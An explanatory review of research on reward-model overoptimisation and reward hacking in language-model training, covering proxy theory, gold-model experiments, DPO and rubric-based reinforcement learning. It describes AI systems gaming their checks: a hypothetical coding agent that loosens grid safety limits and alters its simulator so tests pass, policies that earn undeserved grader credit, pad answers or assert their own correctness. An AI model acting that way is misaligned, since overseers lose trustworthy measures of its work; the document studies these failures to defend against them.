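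Wang and Huang also claim that the problem grows without limit as a system gets more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. The evaluated share therefore falls towards zero. But their proof assumes that a smaller share means a larger loss, which their earlier result doesn't show. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, evaluating one dimension out of 100 loses only 0.5% of total quality. If nobody evaluates anything, the loss is zero, because the system then follows the true values, like the contractor on a fixed wage. The claim is more plausible if λ is close to 1. They propose experiments to test their predictions but report none.

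### Objectives fixed in advance

In the cases so far, the people who design the proxy know, or could find out, what they have left out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe in a complex environment. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance. A very capable system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

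One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and triggers a shutdown, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent that acted at random would be useless but safe, because it would probably never get a change accepted.

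Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average result a policy can achieve if nobody uses any information about the environment or what people want. The *primordial value* is the best average result of competently maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. An outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

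A simplified version of their theorem shows why safety takes so much information. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. One outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the safe ones are scattered at random. The system will pick the outcome with the highest proxy score in the attainable group. For the result to be safe half the time, the proxy must therefore have a safe outcome at the top of about half the groups. The minimum information is:

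number of groups × (v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)))

Here v is the required probability of a safe result and q is the share of safe outcomes. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4,000 bits of information about what people want. The general theorem has the same form but replaces the number of groups with 1/p, where p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome.

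If there are a million groups, the minimum is 4 million bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Making safe outcomes rarer raises the minimum surprisingly little, from 4 bits per group to 14 if only one outcome in a billion is safe.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the designer needs an impractical amount of information because they assume that one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer needs a list of millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying a safe outcome takes less information than specifying every detail of it, and how much less depends on how many details matter. Their theorem gives a general lower bound, and whether that bound is impractical to meet depends on these estimates.

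The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But a person who learns that one overdose is harmful will expect others to be harmful too. In an extension, Marklund and colleagues allow outcomes within a known group to share the same value, with no connection between groups. They argue that the minimum could remain enormous, because a whole group may be as hard to attain as a single outcome. The extension still leaves out the gradual similarities that reward models rely on. Both versions assume that what is attainable is unrelated to what people want, which is questionable for an electricity grid or a hospital, since people built these to serve their purposes.

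The theorem applies only to a system that finds the best policy for its objective. Marklund and colleagues argue that limiting a system's capability by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and still produce value, and call this "Goldilocks' Law". They model the limit with a KL penalty that keeps the system close to policies chosen without information. They prove that if those policies sometimes differ in their actual value, then however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better result than the contemporary value.

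The theorem proves less than its name suggests. Its proof constructs a proxy equal to a small multiple of the target plus random noise, and shows that the target begins to rise as optimisation starts. Suppose two policies have true values of 0 and 1, the system initially chooses each half the time, and the multiple is 0.1. With an optimisation strength of 0.1, the average value rises from 0.5 to only about 0.5025. The theorem does not show that the gain can be large, or that a proxy with systematic errors, such as a reward model that favours long answers, would produce any gain.

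The assumption that the designer fixes the objective in advance is often false, because developers collect new comparisons and some update their rubrics during training. Marklund and colleagues recommend continually learning people's preferences, similar to the regular reviews in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. They also leave open whether their results apply to a system that stops learning before deployment, because it no longer explicitly maximises its training objective. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it did.

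## How much optimisation a proxy can bear

Marklund and colleagues argue that an imperfect proxy can be useful if a system optimises it by the right amount. That amount depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes, and their theorem doesn't show how to find it.

### Selecting on error

Random errors that are independent of the target do the least harm. Suppose the target values of a policy's answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of 100 draws from this bell curve averages 2.5. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected proxy score of about 3.5. On average, half of that score comes from the error, so the answer's expected target value is about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the proxy were perfect.

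| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence, at most | Expected proxy | Expected target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The KL figures are in nats and come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The formula gives an upper bound, which best-of-n reaches only if no two answers tie. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for any n.

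*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* contains a proof of the general rule for bell curves centred on zero:

expected target = proxy score × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of the target, only a quarter of a high score reflects the target. But with independent error of this kind, the fraction is always positive, so the expected target keeps rising with the proxy, though by less. If the target falls while the proxy rises, there must be another cause, such as extremely large errors, errors that depend on the target, or answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

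### Extremely large errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above s shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as s grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so the gain or loss on a single day can exceed the net change over the rest of the year. A distribution that is not heavy-tailed, such as a bell curve, is called light-tailed.

Suppose a proxy is exact except for a glitch that affects one answer in 1,000. The glitch adds a random amount to the score, usually large enough to outweigh any difference in the target. Best-of-n then usually picks a glitched answer whenever it draws one, and the quality of that answer is a matter of luck.

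| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one glitch | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for a system that accepts only answers above some proxy score. If the error is independent of the target and its tails are sufficiently heavier than the target's, raising the threshold far enough brings the accepted answers' average target value back to what it was under the base policy. If instead the error has light enough tails and the target has no upper limit, that average grows without limit as the threshold rises.

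A KL penalty doesn't prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose the chance that the base policy's answer gets a proxy score above s is 1/s³, so it scores above 10,000 once in 10¹² times. A policy that does so once in a thousand times adds at least 10 points to the average score. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02 nats, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the chance of a score above s were e^(−s), the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the chi-squared penalty would be about a million. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but they don't prove that training would find it.

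They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could exploit for more than a tiny gain. Giving the best one 1% of the time would use up 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors have light tails too, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

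A score with fixed limits, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, cannot have heavy-tailed errors. Developers can impose limits on other scores, but this is a drawback if the target itself has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, so it has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses. Even with limits, a moderate error can still give a bad answer the highest score.

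### Errors that depend on the target

Even light-tailed errors can make the target fall if they are larger for some answers than for others. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact when an answer's target value is above 1 or below −1, but has a random error for the mediocre answers in between. The error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and averages zero at every target value, so a check for bias would not detect it.

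If a developer accepts only answers with a proxy score of at least 1, the accepted answers have an average target value of 0.74. The average drops to 0.57 with a threshold of 2 and to 0.32 with a threshold of 4. Very few answers are truly worth 4, so nearly all the answers accepted at that threshold are mediocre ones that scored high because of random error.

For these bell curves, the average approaches 1 as the threshold rises further, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. An answer worth 1 needs a smaller error to pass than an answer worth 0, and under a bell curve this advantage grows with the threshold.

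Either way, the average target value stays bounded as the proxy score rises, whereas with an independent error of the same kind the average would rise without limit.

### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provided the foundational measurements of overoptimisation. Human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold score changed.

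The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it wears off, and both differ between the two methods. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

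Larger reward models reached higher peaks, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once lowered the average loss on new pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684 (chance is 0.693), while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

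The size of the language model mattered less, though the researchers tested only two sizes. The language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold-score curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

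A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but not the gold score at a given divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early. This result may depend on the training settings used.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If the coefficients stay the same and distances are additive across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. They did not test this prediction.

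The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the gold score for a single question can fall and then rise again. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

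The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as much longer ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the target, since the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. Neither experiment separates these explanations, and they are compatible because an answer that is far too long has both a large error and a low target value.

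### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first training a reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal trained policy to give the reward:

r = β × log(new probability / base probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the language model directly, using the policy itself as the reward model.

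This doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with ones written by people.

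As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak constraints on the divergence, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

The earlier formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data are therefore stronger evidence for the hump than for either formula.

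The cause must differ somewhat from the one in the OpenAI experiment, because these methods never use a reward model to score new answers. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave the probabilities of unseen answers largely undetermined. Suppose the base policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely, whether the policy gives each of them half the time or gives each 1% of the time and some unseen answer C 98% of the time. In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, all three methods shifted probability to sequences not in the data.

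### How much the comparisons can support

More comparisons make a proxy more reliable, but the OpenAI researchers found no simple formula for this effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much the target can rise above its average under the base policy:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of the target. In the model, there is a large collection of possible answers whose target values are drawn independently from a normal distribution. For each prompt, a randomly chosen share p of these answers is relevant. If p is 1, every comparison is useful for every prompt, and if p is 0.001, a given answer matters for only one prompt in a thousand. So p roughly measures how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

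The proof derives two separate limits:

- **The KL budget.** For any positive number t, a general inequality about KL divergence limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).
- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which 2pM are relevant to a prompt on average. The policy knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gives an average result. The best it can do is to pick the highest of about 2pM draws from a bell curve, which on average is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The 1 allows for falling back on an average answer.

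Best-of-100 with a perfect proxy comes close to the first limit. Its KL divergence of 3.6 allows a gain of 2.7σ, and the actual gain is 2.5σ.

The ceiling rises very slowly with the amount of data. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons lifts the limit set by the data from 5.2σ to 5.6σ if p = 1, and from 3.6σ to 4.2σ if p = 0.001. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the ceiling, so the slow growth is not just a weakness of the proof. The ceiling levels off once the KL budget K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), which for 300,000 comparisons is 13.3 nats if p = 1 and 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. This levelling off doesn't by itself explain why the target falls.

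In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters compared answers to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. This table shows how well four curves fit the peaks for the smallest proxy, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

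| Peak gain grows with | R², exact labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, but for the larger ones √(log M) fits significantly better when the labels are exact. The R² of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract holds only for exact labels. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, √(log M) had an R² of 94.7% to 96.3%.

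Each curve also had a freely chosen starting level and slope, so the fits test the curve's shape but not the height of the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons cover just two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

The theory also treats every answer as unrelated to the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about answers outside the data. Yet all the test answers in the experiment were new, and the proxies did well on them because reward models learn features that many answers share. The theory accounts for this only loosely, through p, which nobody has measured.

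### Errors among the best answers

Two proxies with the same number of errors can tolerate very different amounts of optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that errors among the best answers matter most. They rank the base policy's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), once by the target and once by the proxy. The ideal trained policy multiplies the base policy's probability of an answer with proxy rank u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 times as large at the top of the ranking as at the bottom, so mistakes at the bottom hardly matter.

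The KL divergence depends only on β, whichever answers the proxy misranks. The formula in *Chasing the Tail* gives these chances that an answer from the trained policy is better than one from the base policy:

| Proxy | KL 1.3 | KL 2.9 | KL 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Puts the best 10% in reverse order | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| Puts the worst 90% in reverse order | 64% | 97% | 99.9% |

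With little optimisation, the proxy that misranks only the best answers works almost as well as a perfect one. As optimisation increases, its results level off and then get slightly worse. The proxy that misranks 90% of answers gives poor results at first but almost perfect ones by the end. A developer who picked the proxy with the higher overall accuracy would have the wrong one for heavy optimisation.

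The calculation assumes that answers with the same target value always get the same proxy score. It therefore leaves out random errors and biases, such as a preference for length, that give equally good answers different scores.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make rubrics more accurate for the best answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, compared two strong answers and added criteria that distinguished them. In one medical example, both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

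An 8-billion-parameter model was trained with each kind of rubric. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's medical answers with those of a stronger version of the same model, and HealthBench provided a second measure.

| Rubrics revised with | Comparisons won | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
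| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of excellent answers from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, models trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics revised only once, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained with the most thoroughly revised rubrics declined much later.

The revised rubrics were also more accurate, but the evidence that greater accuracy on strong answers caused the improvement is mixed. On pairs of strong answers, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 in 40.3% of cases before revision and 47.9% after revision with varied answers. (These figures are below 50% because ties counted as errors.) Revision with four pairs from a single model raised agreement to 49.2%, yet the policy trained with those rubrics did slightly worse. On weaker answers, revision with the varied pairs raised agreement from 66.2% to 69.8%.

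### Models in place of people

All these experiments use a model's score in place of the target. This allows thousands of answers to be measured at every stage, and it is enough to show that one score can keep rising while a stronger score falls. It is weaker evidence of where the peak would be if people judged the answers.

The main difficulty is that the proxy and the gold model can make the same mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the gold score keeps rising after readers have begun to find the answers worse, so the measured peak comes too late. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions correlation between reward models as a reason its results might not carry over to real settings. Its gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows that a gold score is itself a proxy.

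Human labels can also fail to match the target. The same paper cites a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the people judging it could not tell the difference. An experiment that treats the labels as the target cannot detect such failures.

Comparisons between proxies under the same gold model are probably more reliable than the exact position of a peak, because a shared error affects both sides, though not always equally. The finding that larger reward models and more data allow more optimisation is therefore more reliable than any particular estimate of a safe KL divergence. Even so, Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, and the weaker fits with noisy labels suggest that such tests may need more data.

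GPT-4.1 agrees closely with physicians on HealthBench, but the two may disagree much more often about answers from a policy trained against a similar model.

The proxy and the judge are more closely connected in the rubric experiment, since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreement between two models would not blur the effect of the revisions. But the judge may then reward a policy for learning GPT-4.1's own preferences. They found a sign of this when they trained ordinary reward models on GPT-4.1's comparisons of medical answers. Adding answers from a stronger model to the training data raised the win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, while the HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. They suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that the judge favours. HealthBench is only a partly independent check, since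 its standard grader is also GPT-4.1.

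## What training against a rubric does to answers

Training a language model against a rubric raises its rubric score, but two studies from 2026 found that its answers can get worse at the same time. This could happen because the grader gives points for criteria that the answer does not meet, because no criterion covers an important fault, or because the weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones.

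*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, presents evidence for grader errors and missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal and attributes it to the weighted sum. Both studies used small open Qwen models, trained mostly on prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics.

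### Points the answer did not earn

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, on medical and on science questions, each with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All other settings were the same. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

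The researchers checked the answers every 25 training steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training grader had failed at the previous check and now passed. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the grader newly passes criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points. If all three panel models agree in rejecting only the first, the rate is 10/20, or 50%, even if two of them also reject the second. Because a rejection counts only when it is unanimous, the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

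| Questions | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise even if the model collects no more undeserved points than before, because real improvements run out and errors make up a larger share of the new points. The panel's scores show whether the model is still improving. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak grader's score kept rising. Training therefore helped the model meet the rubric overall, but the later steps made it slightly worse at doing so.

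HealthBench scores followed a similar course. With the weak grader, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain (a quarter, according to the paper). With the strong grader, they reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort all 53,447 undeserved credits. The errors fell into three types of similar size:

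- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for a dose and a daily maximum, and the grader accepts an answer that gives only the dose.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the grader fills in the reason itself.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion asks for a specific warning about kidney damage, and the grader accepts a general remark about kidneys.

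The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Using the strong grader therefore reduced the number of errors without eliminating any type.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which the model claims in its answer that the answer is correct, and the grader can give high scores for the claim. The researchers regraded such answers with instructions to look for supporting text. The original grader had often given full marks to every answer to a prompt, so the rubric score could no longer be used to distinguish those answers.

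In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. This group is also partly from Scale AI, so the replication is not fully independent. GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger reference grader. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, scores from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. On ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, scores from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then every science answer reached the length limit, and late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

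Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either grader could not produce this pattern, because it would shift that grader's whole curve up or down without changing whether the curve rises or falls. A reference grader whose errors change as the answers change could still produce it. Yang and colleagues also cite CHERRL, an experiment in which researchers put known biases into a grader and observed the policy exploiting them.

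The amount of undeserved credit that remains under a strong grader is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on answers from GPT-4 models. The panel members had macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, and the strong training grader had 80.1 and 80.2, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be the panel's own mistakes. The weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only three to seven points below the others on these ordinary answers, but the difference after training was very large.

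### A stopping signal without a second grader

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the model in training. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the model finds these answers with the rubric in view and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is:

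gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap close to zero means the model now writes much as it would if it could read the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score always peaked at or near the end, so under the weak grader it gave no signal to stop. By the panel's measure, missing that signal did little harm. Across the three model sizes, stopping when the training grader's score peaked would have lost 0.45% to 1.81% of the best panel score, compared with at most 0.13% for stopping when the gap peaked.

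The untrained model already did well on the medical rubrics when it could read them. The panel gave it 0.75, about twice the best score that a model trained with the weak grader reached without seeing the rubric. But the gap measures how closely the model imitates its own rubric-guided answers, whether or not they are good, so it cannot reveal a bad rubric.

### Faults the rubric does not mention

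Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults that no criterion covers by comparing the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

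The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated this with questions from HealthBench:

| Quality | RubricHub: untrained | RubricHub: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
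| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

They argue that this happens because rubrics are better at listing what an answer should contain than what it should avoid. They sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. *Presence criteria*, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, had 90.2% of the weight. *Absence criteria*, which check for errors or unwanted content, had only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

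Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For the same question, versions that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the proportion of incorrect claims was unrelated to how many criteria they met (−0.01), so the additional errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. The rating scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so it penalises a longer answer even if its error rate is the same.

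The judges without a rubric also had criteria. They had instructions to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall rating, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are close to a short general rubric that explicitly counts conciseness and relevance. The reversal therefore shows that two descriptions of a good answer conflict, and deciding that the general one is closer to the target takes a further judgement. It probably is closer for a frightened patient, but a student may want the longer answer.

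The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs, and judges without it preferred the untrained model in 57%. Absence criteria carry 22.5% of HealthBench's weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues see the weaker effect as consistent with this better balance. But nobody had trained the model on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can explain the verdicts with the rubric but not why the overall rating without one fell by only 0.24 instead of 1.02. The questions must also differ in some way that affects the rating.

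A stronger grader also reduced the loss of quality. In ratings by GPT-5.4, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Grader errors therefore account for a considerable part of the decline. The evidence that missing criteria caused the rest is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not add those criteria and retrain. They also trained each configuration only once.

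### Easy points in place of important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the criteria but changes how they are turned into a reward. Its main experiments train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and repeat each run three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro grades the answers on two measures. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly and prominently.

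Training with the usual weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. Mahmoud and colleagues instead saw HealthBench scores rise before they fell, but those scores are close to what this study calls coverage, so a rise in them is weak evidence that answers became more appropriate.

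One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the reply failed both physician criteria. One criterion is a referral with enough urgency and not too many words, and the other is either seeking more information or giving advice for the likely scenarios.

The researchers then changed the reward in several ways. In the simplest, they sorted each list of criteria into two to five groups without changing the wording, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. They also tried a single rating from 1 to 10 for the whole list. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the answer earns no points for that group. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turns 32 criteria into four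 groups, covering the emergency, the possible causes, the expected tests and clear communication. An answer earns no points for the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
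| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates, but didn't help. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the single rating recovered nearly 40%. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, though these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

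A strict rule that every criterion must hold doesn't seem essential. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and one that put all criteria into a single group scored 36.9. In all the more successful rewards, no criterion earns points on its own.

The researchers also added a KL penalty. At the strongest setting, the weighted sum scored 49.3 for appropriateness but kept only a third of its gain in coverage. At a medium setting, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, against 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. This 20-point difference in appropriateness is the largest in favour of changing the aggregation. At the strongest setting, the difference was only 4.3 points, just below the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as their requirement.

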